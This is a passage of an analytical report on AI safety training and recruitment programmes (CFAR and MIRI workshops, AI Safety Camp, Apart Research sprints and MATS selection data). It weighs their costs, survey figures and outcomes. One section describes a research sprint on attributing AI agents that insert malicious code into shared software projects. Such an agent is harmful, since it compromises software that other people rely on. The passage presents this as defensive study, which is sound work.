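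One commenter, who had left an earlier CFAR workshop just as confused as the applicant, thought the applicant had understood the arguments rather well and that MIRI had lost a clear thinker. Another thought most people at such events could ignore the hiring side more easily than the applicant, but had often seen the same problem at rationalist and effective altruist gatherings.

MIRI didn't require its recruits to share all its priorities. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, joined in 2018 and kept working largely on his own projects. He told the applicant that some of them needed outside feedback and wouldn't work if done in private, and that MIRI gave him a lot of freedom to choose what he worked on. But Kmett already had a reputation. An unknown applicant was in a weaker position to disagree, and MIRI had less other evidence to judge him by.

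### CFAR's role in MIRI's hiring

In October 2021, in a LessWrong discussion prompted by an account of psychological harm around MIRI and CFAR, an outside commenter guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and 40% something else. Salamon answered that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. Nobody seems to have calculated the 60% figure from budgets or staff time.

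According to a former CFAR staff member, most of CFAR's work between 2015 and 2018 had little to do with hiring for MIRI, though CFAR ran the summer programme and looked out for promising people at its ordinary workshops. Some of its staff then started AI Risk for Computer Scientists as a more or less independent project. By the same account, it gradually became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. MIRI paid the direct costs and lent researchers to help teach.

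Someone who signed up for an ordinary CFAR workshop to improve their thinking might also have attracted a recruiter's attention. Many participants would have welcomed the opportunity. But CFAR had a reason to favour techniques and topics useful to MIRI, and the public had less reason to expect that from an organisation that offered to teach reasoning in general.

### What CFAR's workshops did for people

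CFAR studied whether its general workshops helped participants. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* surveyed people about a week before a four-day workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who filled in the first survey, 135 also answered the second. The workshops took place between February 2014 and April 2015, so the study doesn't cover the retreats for programmers.

Keys, a researcher at CFAR, reported the changes as effect sizes:

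*d* = (average after − average before) ÷ standard deviation before

If *d* is 0.3, the average person after the workshop would have been at about the 62nd percentile of the group before it, instead of the 50th. The study had 24 main measures, and 13 improved by a statistically significant amount. Chance alone would produce about one. These are some of the results:

| Measure | *d* | Significant? |
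|---|---|---|
| Planning and completing projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Feeling that emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people pick up useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Discussing one's biases, faults and plans with others | 0.02 | No |
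| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The study provided little evidence on whether people reasoned better. It tested for four common errors, but gave each question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody would see it twice. This left the groups too small to detect three of the errors at all. The fourth test was a logic puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. Of those asked before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those asked afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

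The two largest improvements are also among the least trustworthy, because participants rated themselves and the workshop had taught them that planning for obstacles and making use of one's emotions were good. Keys warns that participants may have learned which answer sounded better. He was collecting ratings from their friends as a check, but hadn't yet analysed them.

He dealt more convincingly with the people who didn't reply. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be 69% as large as the reported ones, so an effect of 0.45 would become 0.31. CFAR also pressed people from two of the workshops until 88% had answered, and their average effect was the same as the whole sample's.

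The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and make them wait a year. People might therefore have improved anyway, perhaps because they had signed up when their lives felt stuck. Keys countered that happiness doesn't normally rise during people's twenties, and that those who answered the second survey later hadn't improved more. He also asked five CFAR staff whether people tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives. Their answers averaged 0.4 on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high), but this is weak evidence because the staff were guessing. A small randomised trial in 2012 had also found gains in emotional stability and in confidence about solving problems, which makes it more likely that those two effects are real.

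The workshops probably left many participants a little happier and better organised. Those are useful qualities in a researcher, but the study didn't measure participants' effect on the world, and it can't show whether CFAR's teaching made anyone better at AI safety research.

### Why the workshops ended, and what MIRI did next

The last workshops for computer scientists took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic made them impossible. They did not resume once vaccines were available. A CFAR staff member said in 2021 that this was mainly because MIRI had ended the research programmes it had been hiring for. In 2023 MIRI still had no plans for more workshops.

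There had been signs of trouble in the research. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. When he graded the published work, two areas matched his prediction and three fell short:

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoners that are part of the world they reason about | 3 | 1 |
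| Delegating safely to other agents, including successors | 2 | 1 |
| Conflicts between a system and its own parts | 2 | 2 |
| Other work | 2 | 2 |

The fourth area included *Risks from Learned Optimization*. MIRI warned that these grades were a poor guide to its overall progress because it had kept more of its research secret than Garrabrant had expected. It called progress on the secret software work steady and significant, though much slower than it would have liked.

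In December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the work to keep it as the institute's main effort. MIRI had spent about two years flying programmers to retreats in California to recruit for it. Any good the retreats did must therefore have come mostly through participants who went elsewhere or recruits who later left. Shlegeris, for example, went on to lead Redwood Research, though he had joined MIRI by the summer of 2018 and helped run the retreats.

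MIRI, which had once asked programmers to help build safer AI, looked for new research directions for a while but grew more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment before companies built AI more capable than people. In January 2024 it announced that its priorities were policy, public communication and research, in that order. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. It parted with its agent foundations team later that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that argues for an international halt.

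## First research projects without credentials: AI Safety Camp and weekend sprints

Selective fellowships ask applicants what research they have already done. Someone who has only taken a course or worked through a reading list has little to list, and outside a university nobody is responsible for giving them a first project. AI Safety Camp puts such people in small teams that work part-time on a project for about three months. Linda Linsefors, a physicist by training, started the camp in 2018, and Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder, still helps to run it.

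### How the camp works

AI Safety Camp invites people with a project idea to lead it, then helps them find a team. For the 2026 camp, applicants qualified to lead a research project if they were at least a year into a doctorate, had finished a programme such as MATS or an earlier camp, or had been a research intern at a safety organisation. Other research experience could also count. Everyone who applied on time got a call with an organiser and three weeks to improve the proposal, and the organisers judged only the improved version. The camp also asks leads what harm a project might do, and rejects any it expects to help AI capabilities more than safety.

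Newcomers then apply to particular projects, and each lead chooses a team. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* offered 27 projects. Applications were open for about three weeks in November 2025, and the teams worked from 12 January to 19 April 2026. They met once a week, and the organisers expected each member to work ten hours a week, about 140 hours in all. The camp had no money for stipends.

Entry requirements vary by project. One lead planned to simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs, where companies might misreport their activity and inspectors would catch only some of those that did. Participants needed to know Python and some probability. Another lead wanted people to write scripts for short YouTube videos about losing control of AI, and would take complete newcomers, especially if they had worked with video. A project on using consumer pressure to change AI companies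 excluded rationalists and transhumanists, even though the programme advertises on LessWrong.

The tenth camp, in 2025, received 405 applications for 32 projects. If its teams were about as big as the previous year's, between a third and two fifths of applicants got in, a much higher share than the selective fellowships accept.

The camp relies on project leads instead of established mentors. According to Linsefors, well-known researchers have little time, so a programme built around them has to stay small. The camp draws on a much larger group of people who will give their time in exchange for help with a project. A lead has to write a workable plan and do a good share of the work, which she thinks is much easier than being a general mentor.

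The drawback is that an inexperienced lead may spend three months taking an inexperienced team in a useless direction. For the 2024 camp, Linsefors accepted any project that had a reasonable plan, a coherent explanation of how it might help and no large risk of harm. She thought that the solution to alignment might be something nobody had come up with yet, and that participants, as adults, could decide what was worth their time. One person from the previous camp told the organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

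Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, valued both experiences but thought this policy expected too much of people new to the field. He wanted the organisers to insist on a strong argument for each project's usefulness. Linsefors replied that they already required an argument that made sense. The organisers have since moved some way towards Leong's view, and in their 2026 fundraiser they promised to check the assumptions behind each proposal more strictly.

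Marcel Mir joined the 2024 camp with no background in AI research, just after finishing a master's degree in technology law. The team worked on a simple technical way for AI developers to meet a European requirement to be open about their training data, and Mir handled copyright and data protection law. The project became a submission to an official EU consultation. Later, when about to start work at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels, Mir called the camp "my gate into AI governance" in a comment under one of its fundraising appeals, where satisfied people are the most likely to comment.

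### Arb Research's assessment

In 2024 Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, estimated how many researchers the camp had produced who would not otherwise have joined the field. They considered adding such researchers the camp's main effect, because three months part-time seemed too short to make a lasting difference to how hard or how well people work.

Arb surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. To counter response bias, it also looked up the careers of 101 people from camps 4 to 6, which had all run online and had ended long enough ago for participants to have published something.

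Of the 101, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Some of the 21 had already done research in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. Arb excluded them, which left eight people who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
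| Plausibly changed career because of the camp | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The last row counts everyone who didn't answer the survey as not converted by the camp. That is almost certainly too pessimistic, since Arb found eight likely conversions in just three camps. Another eight survey respondents said they were already heading towards safety research and the camp had nudged them along. Holton and Yagudin estimated the conversion rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

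Holton, who did the investigation, had expected virtually everyone to be on the way into AI safety already, and was surprised by the number of clear exceptions. Of the eight, the report describes Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as typical and Alex Mallen, then at the research group EleutherAI, as the most impactful.

### The cost of a new researcher

Arb turned the conversion rate into a cost with a simple formula:

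cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants per year × conversion rate)

The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. If the camp turned 10% of them into new researchers, it would produce 10 a year, and at 5% it would produce five.

| Yearly budget | Cost if 10% convert | Cost if 5% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
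| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The report's headline range, $12,000 to $30,000, leaves out the best and worst cases.

Holton and Yagudin compared this with the Long-Term Future Fund's upskilling grants to individuals, which averaged $53,000 for a year. Even if every grant had produced someone who would not otherwise have become a researcher, the camp would be cheaper in three of the four cases.

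The fund also paid about $80,000 to support a working researcher for a year. The report therefore describes a funder's choice as spending that amount on a year of an established researcher's work or about $40,000 on creating a new researcher. It doesn't explain why the $40,000 figure is higher than its headline range.

This comparison depends on who pays the new researcher afterwards. If a university or company pays, the funder has gained a researcher's whole career for $40,000. If the original funder pays, the researcher's first year costs it $120,000 ($40,000 + $80,000), which is a good use of money only if the field is short of capable people rather than money to employ them. Holton guessed that new researchers were worth more than extra funding for established ones, but said this depended heavily on one's view of the field.

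A commenter from MATS objected that a funder can't really choose between the two, because established researchers have to come from somewhere. The commenter thought people who could train newcomers were in the shortest supply.

### Weak points in the estimate

The calculation combines conversion rates from camps held between 2020 and 2022 with budgets for camps that had not happened yet. The camp changed a good deal in between. Its fourth edition had 32 participants besides the leads. Its ninth had 130, and by then leads joined through an open application. If these larger camps convert only 2% of participants, the cost per researcher is $30,000 to $150,000.

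Ellen considers the third and fourth editions of AI Safety Camp the worst so far, because he was burned out during one and the pandemic forced the other online at short notice. Arb's sample includes the fourth.

The camp's actual income gives a rough check on the budgets. EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* lists $600,000 in grants up to July 2022, but the organisers later froze $255,000 of that after one of their funders went bankrupt. If the remaining $345,000 paid for all 249 participants, and 7.9% of them became researchers because of the camp, the cost was about $17,500 for each of those 20 people. The true figure is higher because this leaves out later grants and the organisers' unpaid work, but the estimate suggests that Arb's range was not grossly wrong for the early camps.

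Neither calculation includes the participants' time. A hundred people working 140 hours each put in 14,000 hours, or 1,400 hours per new researcher at a 10% conversion rate and 2,800 at 5%. At $20 an hour, that time adds $28,000 to $56,000 per researcher, several times what the camp spends on the smaller budget and nearly as much as it spends on the larger one. Participants presumably gained something, such as skills or the knowledge that research didn't suit them, but the grants Arb used for comparison paid people for their hours.

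The 7.9% figure is eight people out of a sample of 101, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

The definition of "researcher" is also generous, since one publication on AI is enough. It is too strict in other ways, because it misses people who went into policy, management or unpublished technical work, and it might have missed Mir. Arb also excluded everyone with earlier AI research experience, which ruled out anyone the camp had persuaded to move from ordinary AI research to safety.

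The organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment. Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication.

Leech was also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the report presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Leaving him out would reduce the survey result from 4 of 24 (17%) to 3 of 23 (13%). It would make little difference to the cost estimate, which is based on the tracked careers, though Holton and Yagudin had to judge for themselves which of those careers the camp had changed.

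Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. One commenter left a job and spent four months on a camp project and general study, which led to EleutherAI's online community and BlueDot's course. The commenter later did two rounds of MATS and received a grant for independent research. If the camp, BlueDot and MATS each count this person as a researcher they produced, their combined totals will include the same researcher three times.

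Arb's method, however, gives no credit for getting people into the field sooner. Ariel Gil, who works at the AI Standards Lab, which began as a camp project, guesses that full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later without the camp. The method would leave out that extra year of work because Gil would not count as a conversion.

### The dispute over counting researchers

Arb did not try to measure how good the new researchers were. A commenter on the report suggested comparing the camp with a model that counts "quality-adjusted" years of research. In reply, Arb assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and do ten such years, which gives 333 years per million dollars.

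Another commenter pointed out that the model treats research next year as worth 20% less than research now, and the year after as worth 20% less again. Ten years of work then count as

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5 years

In the model, an engineer's year also counts for a tenth of a scientist's. Arb recalculated, assuming that half the recruits become scientists and ignoring the engineers, and got 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 ≈ 75 years per million dollars. If newcomers take three years to start useful work, the figure roughly halves again, to about 38. Reasonable changes to the assumptions cut the estimate to about a ninth of its original value, without any assessment of the research itself.

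The argument was less polite in the comments on a post in which AI Safety Camp warned that its ninth edition might be its last. One commenter thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing to pay. He argued that a few people do most of the valuable research, so the camp should be judged by the total value of its alumni's work instead of the number of alumni. He thought the best newcomers now went to MATS or straight to the AI companies. Nearly all the papers the organisers listed dated from 2021 or earlier. The two later ones had appeared in a second-tier journal and a workshop, although the previous camp had 52 participants.

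A camp's estimated effect can depend heavily on whether it is measured by the number of researchers it produces or by the value of their work. Suppose a camp produces eight researchers, of whom seven each do one unit of valuable work and one does 43. If the most productive researcher would have joined the field anyway, the number of researchers the camp added falls by 12.5%, from eight to seven, but the value of their work falls by 86%, from 50 units to seven.

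The camp's own figures on follow-up funding are similarly lopsided. In 2025 AI Safety Camp reported that projects begun there had gone on to receive about $1.4 million. Roughly 65% of it went to two projects. One on policy for high-risk AI received $594,000, and one on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, which Ellen leads himself, received $305,000. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical project, though grants don't measure a project's value.

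Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research who had given the camp €5,000, defended it. He thought there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without the 2022 camp. His project there grew into work that was still going on at Apollo, and four of the six people on his team had been through a camp. He also pointed out that the camp had listed only eight papers in total even in the years people agreed were good, so a short recent list didn't show that it had got worse.

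Linsefors agreed that a few people matter far more than the rest, and said it would count heavily against the camp if it had no very successful alumni. She named Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder, as an alumnus with many later papers, but she wasn't sure how well such people would have done without the camp. Hobbhahn gave most of the credit to people, a grant and MATS, which suggests her doubt is justified.

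Linsefors also argued that anyone who thinks only selective programmes are worth running must believe both that only the top people matter and that those programmes never reject anyone they should have taken. She called the second belief "kind of insane", and pointed to people who got into MATS after doing the camp. But critics can accept that selection is imperfect and still believe that the people it misses are seldom good enough to justify the cost of finding them. At the camp's prices, finding one researcher like Bushnaq every few years might be enough to justify running it.

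Counting researchers is therefore a poor measure of the camp's value, but the critics didn't offer a better one. The commenter who wanted to add up the value of alumni's research said he didn't have time.

### The funding crisis and the camp in 2026

The camp's largest early grant was $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the organisers froze most of the money in case they had to give it back. They stopped paying salaries in mid-2023, and the staff member who handled operations left. Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers in early 2024, with 130 participants on 26 projects. They announced that they couldn't afford to work unpaid again.

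Oliver Habryka recommended that the Long-Term Future Fund refuse an application for what he thought was the 2023 camp. He evaluated the proposed leads and teams one by one and was excited about only a small fraction of them. He felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps but thought the leads were now much worse, so he didn't want to rely on the camp's past record, as he thought Arb had done. This is one person's view of the research plans, but if he is right, the conversion rates from camps 4 to 6 may no longer apply.

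The organisers looked for private donors instead. They asked for at least $28,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund and eventually raised $65,500 there for the tenth edition. Other donors gave another $37,500. Austin Chen, who gave a small amount to the next appeal, was unsure whether the lack of other funders meant that the camp had got worse or only that its organisers were bad at raising money. He also disliked its support for projects that campaign to stop or pause AI development. Ellen, who selects those projects and believes that nobody can make AI safe if it is more capable than people, replied that most of the camp's projects were about technical safety.

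The camp has kept going on this kind of funding. Its tenth edition led to published papers and follow-up grants, and AI Safety Camp (2025) says some team members moved into full-time safety work. For the eleventh edition, the organisers told donors that $15,000 would support ten projects without a full programme, $40,000 would pay for 25 projects, and $300,000 would cover 40 with stipends. The 27 unpaid projects that ran in 2026 were close to the $40,000 option.

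In late January 2026, Ellen was asking for at least $20,000 for the camp's twelfth edition and had no pledges (*12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*). The Survival and Flourishing Fund then offered to match up to $90,000 in donations made by the end of March. According to AI Safety Camp, Linsefors has returned to research and the number of projects on stopping or pausing AI has doubled to ten. The camp appears to be going ahead, since Larkin's map of programmes on the website cleverhack lists team applications for 13 to 29 November 2026.

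The organisers count 43 jobs in AI safety and ten new organisations among their alumni, and say these are only the ones they know about. The list includes a job at OpenAI, which they now consider harmful.

### Apart Research's weekend sprints

Apart Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might manipulate people, runs weekend research competitions, called sprints, that anyone can join as a first project. Its *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11 to 13 December, is free and online, and people signing up can tick "No prior experience".

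That sprint is about AI agents involved in security incidents. An agent that slips malicious code into a shared software project might be acting on its own or following a person's instructions. Investigators need to know which, because they can contact or prosecute a person. The agent's text doesn't help, since an AI wrote it in both cases, but the timing of its actions might. An agent acting alone may act at regular scheduled times, while one that a person is steering tends to act after a message arrives and the person has had time to respond.

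Over the three days, teams can collect examples of real agents, simulate agents whose controller they know, or build a method for telling the two kinds apart. Each team submits a written report. The judges award at least $8,000 in prizes, and selected teams continue into Apart's fellowship, where they get mentors and more time to develop the work.

A weekend sprint lets newcomers find out whether they enjoy this kind of work, and gives them a report to show the next programme. They learn little about choosing a research question, because the organisers have already chosen the topic. An AI Safety Camp project takes around 140 hours, so participants have more time to try a first idea and find that it fails.

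Sprints reach far more people than the camp does. Apart Research's *About* gives these totals for 2026:

| Apart's programmes | Total |
|---|---|
| Sprints | over 50 |
| Sprint participants | over 8,700 |
| Projects submitted | over 1,700 |
| Fellows | over 100 |
| Publications | over 60 |

The sprints averaged about 170 people and 34 projects each. The ratios of fellows to participants (100 to 8,700, or about 1%) and of publications to projects (60 to 1,700, or about 3.5%) are not conversion rates, so they don't show what share of people who try a sprint go on to the fellowship or what share of projects become papers.

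The 8,700 may include repeat entries by the same people. If the average participant had entered twice, there would be about 4,350 people and the first figure would double. It would fall if some fellows had never done a sprint, which is possible because Apart also runs fellowships with partner organisations that may recruit in other ways. The 60 publications come from Apart as a whole, which employs its own research scientists, so some may be unrelated to newcomers' weekend projects. People who entered a sprint this autumn have also had no time to become fellows or publish.

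Even a correct figure would be weak evidence of how many safety researchers the sprints produce. A fellowship is itself training, and somebody might do one sprint, join AI Safety Camp and get a job without becoming an Apart fellow. Others are already experienced when they enter, and Apart's sign-up form has an option for people with published work in AI safety and fields for a current job and a LinkedIn profile. Tracking the people who ticked "No prior experience" would give a much better idea of what a weekend does for a beginner.

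## MATS: how fellows are chosen, how they are mentored and what became of them

MATS looks for people who can already do some research, whereas AI Safety Camp is open to beginners. MATS mentors choose whom they will work with.

### A trial at Stanford

MATS began in autumn 2021 as a six-week trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was the only mentor. SERI asked the leaders of the Cambridge reading groups that became BlueDot to name promising participants, then interviewed the people they named.

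The recruits were paid for ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, then each took an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, and wrote a clearer and fuller version of it. Hubinger used these versions to decide who would go on to two months of new research. SERI wanted to help people who had finished a reading group but had no obvious way to get a job working on AI safety.

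MATS originally stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". SERI wanted people who would reason about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. MATS now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security", and most applicants want to do experimental work.

Open Philanthropy funded the start of MATS with $195,000 in grants, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists another $1,008,127 for the second cohort.

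### Working with a mentor

The main programme now lasts 10 to 12 weeks and takes place in Berkeley, in London or online. A fellow usually settles on a project with their mentor in the first few weeks, writes a research plan, and presents a poster at a symposium at the end. In January 2026, MATS warned applicants not to expect a set curriculum or well-defined tasks (MATS, 2026).

Mentors often have only an hour or two a week for technical discussion with fellows, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). About a quarter of that summer's fellows had complete control over their research direction, another quarter chose from a list or were given a project, and the rest were somewhere in between. Roughly half said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the project, while the other half got help with details.

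This may be why alumni value one another so highly. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2024, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The least helpful mentors generally had little time or little experience of mentoring.

MATS also employs research managers, who check in with fellows regularly, help with stalled projects and advise on plans, papers and careers. The role grew out of an earlier coaching service. Rocket and her colleagues explain that fellows had a reason to hide their difficulties from mentors, because mentors helped decide who could stay on. MATS therefore kept the coaches separate from anyone who assessed fellows.

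In summer 2023, 49 of the 60 fellows used the coaching, for an average of 3.4 hours each over the whole programme. Ten fellows used half of all the hours. On average, fellows valued the help at $3,705, but the median was $750, so a few fellows seem to have benefited far more than the rest.

Research managers now work with both the fellow and the mentor. This helps them notice when the two misunderstand each other, but a fellow may be less open with someone who also talks to the mentor. MIRI's retreats had a similar problem because they doubled as job interviews.

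For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS is offering free housing and food, plus $19,200 for the three months, up from $15,000 the previous summer. It also allows up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

### The extension

After the first three months, about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, in which they keep their stipend and mentor but are expected to work more independently. MATS decides who can stay based on mentors' endorsements and reviewers' grades of anonymized research plans and posters. It estimates that fellows spend about 60% of their total time in the extension.

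In spring 2024 the extension was shorter, at four months, and harder to fund, because fellows generally needed their own grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Fifty people applied and 36 got in. Almost all of them told MATS they wanted to stay because their research had only just gained momentum. About 75% went on to publish papers, blog posts or code.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

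The most detailed account of how MATS chooses fellows is an unsigned analysis of MATS data, dated 10 May 2026 and divided into 31 short reports. Its technical notes mention an instruction file for an AI coding agent, so an agent probably did much of the work. In at least two places the text contradicts the tables, which are more reliable.

Until recently, each mentor or team of mentors reviewed its own applicants. That became difficult as the number of applicants rose from 878 for the seventh cohort to about 2,200 for the tenth, according to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. For the tenth, in summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applications centrally before mentors saw any of them. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

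| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Were invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Were ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

A language model first rejected applicants who were clearly below a minimum standard. A language model also scored the remaining applications against rubrics, and this stage removed 1,187 people, far more than the first. Mentors then reviewed the applicants who had chosen them, tested or interviewed most, and ranked the ones they wanted. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waitlist.

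Applicants could choose more than one track. Theory, the programme's original subject, attracted 687 people and the empirical track 1,683. About 600 of the empirical applicants reached the mentors (638 by the analysis's count), and 107 received offers.

### Scoring an applicant

Each empirical applicant received a score between 0 and 4:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

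Technical execution was itself an average of three marks:

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also lowered the mark for research skills if the applicant's experience was not directly relevant to the mentors' work, multiplying it by 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and by 0.60 for experience in a distant one.

Take an invented physicist who has published several papers and writes good software, but has done little machine learning. If each part is marked out of 4, the physicist might get 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 3 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Technical execution comes to 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.8. If the physics counts as adjacent, research skills fall to 3 × 0.85 = 2.55, and the score is

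0.50 × 2.55 + 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.15 × 3 ≈ 2.71

The same person would score 2.93 if the research counted as directly relevant and 2.33 if it counted as distant. That difference of 0.60 is larger than the 0.35 the physicist would gain by improving from 2 to 4, an excellent mark, in machine-learning engineering. The formula therefore gives higher scores to people who have already done research close to AI safety. Turner, who came to alignment from computational chemistry, would probably have lost points under it.

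The score was not a strict cutoff. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score. Nearly everyone in the top fifth reached the mentors, but so did 58% of the second fifth and 16% of the bottom fifth, partly because MATS made exceptions for some applicants. Mentors ranked 29% of the top fifth and less than 1% of the bottom fifth.

The report uses a statistic called the AUC to measure how well the score predicted mentors' choices. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Across all empirical applicants the AUC was 0.82, but this is partly circular, because low scores kept many applicants from reaching a mentor. Among those who reached mentors, it was 0.68.

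So the score was a fair guide to whom mentors would want, but it can't suit all of them equally well. Mentors who study the inner workings of models cared a lot about mathematics and research skills, while those working on ways to oversee and restrain AI systems preferred software engineering and soft skills. The summer fellows had only just started, so nobody could yet check whether people with higher scores did better research.

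### The coding test

MATS had more evidence about an older part of its selection process, a timed programming test from the company CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they got in and with how their mentors later rated them on skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims.

| Cohort | AUC for getting in | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows rated |
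|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with higher marks were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, higher marks were not associated with higher ratings. The groups are small, but combining them gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. A useful positive relationship among fellows is therefore unlikely.

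The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. However, for two reasons, a test can look useless among the people admitted even if it sorted the applicants very well.

The simpler one is that fellows' marks are much more alike than applicants' marks. Height is a great help in basketball, but it predicts less about who plays best in a professional team, where nearly everyone is tall. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and the marks of those admitted on the test are only *u* times as spread out, the correlation among them should be about

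*r′* = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.4, *r′* is 0.22, so a test that worked quite well would appear to work rather badly.

The other reason is that weak programmers get in only if they are good at something else. Imagine nine applicants, one for each combination of a coding mark from 1 to 3 and a research mark from 1 to 3. Each applicant's later performance equals their coding mark plus twice their research mark. The programme admits the six whose marks add up to at least 4.

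| Coding mark | Average performance of all nine | Average performance of the six admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

Each extra coding mark improves performance by a point, yet coding doesn't correlate with performance among the people admitted. The only admitted applicant with a coding mark of 1 has a research mark of 3, while those with a coding mark of 3 include someone with a research mark of 1.

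MATS mentors may have accepted some weaker programmers because they were unusually committed to the programme's aims. This would explain why, in all three cohorts, fellows with worse coding marks tended to get better ratings for commitment, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.33.

According to *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, another part of the analysis, which covers only 87 people, correlations in the wider population would probably be higher. The same caution applies to the coding test. The evidence suggests that MATS shouldn't use small differences in coding marks to choose between strong candidates, but it doesn't show that MATS could admit people who program badly and get equally good results. To find out, MATS would have to admit a few people regardless of their coding marks.

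The mentors' ratings may also be part of the problem, because mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. A single general impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the ratings.

MATS still tests applicants, and empirical applicants for January 2027 could face a coding assessment of three to five hours and a separate test of research taste, meaning judgement about which questions to pursue and how. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the first part of the taste test improved the AUC by 0.05 in summer 2026, though the margin of error just included zero. A new version of the coding test improved it by only 0.01.

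### How predictable are good fellows?

Mentors' ratings are hard to predict, even from all the data in an application. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says that these data explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but its table gives 8% for the seventh cohort, 34% for the eighth and 26% for the ninth.

Even these figures are probably too high, because the report tested its predictions on the same 55 to 67 fellows it had used to make them. With around eight or nine pieces of information about each person in the later two cohorts, chance alone would produce a figure of about 15%. The 8% for the seventh cohort, which was based on less information, is no better than chance.

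A fellow's results also depend on the project and on how well they get on with the mentor, and nobody can judge either from an application. The report calls fine distinctions within the top fifth "largely guesswork". This is discouraging for MATS and for applicants who just miss out, but it would make the programme's effect easier to measure, because the last person admitted and the first person left out would differ so little that comparing them would be fair.

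### The 2024 alumni survey

The 2024 survey covered the first four cohorts, up to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni replied, or 46% of the total. Of these, 78% described their current work as alignment research (49% in a job or internship and 29% independently). One respondent was working on AI capabilities.

Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

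More than half of the alumni didn't answer, and how many of them were doing alignment work makes a great difference. If *q* is the share of these silent alumni who were, the true figure for everyone is

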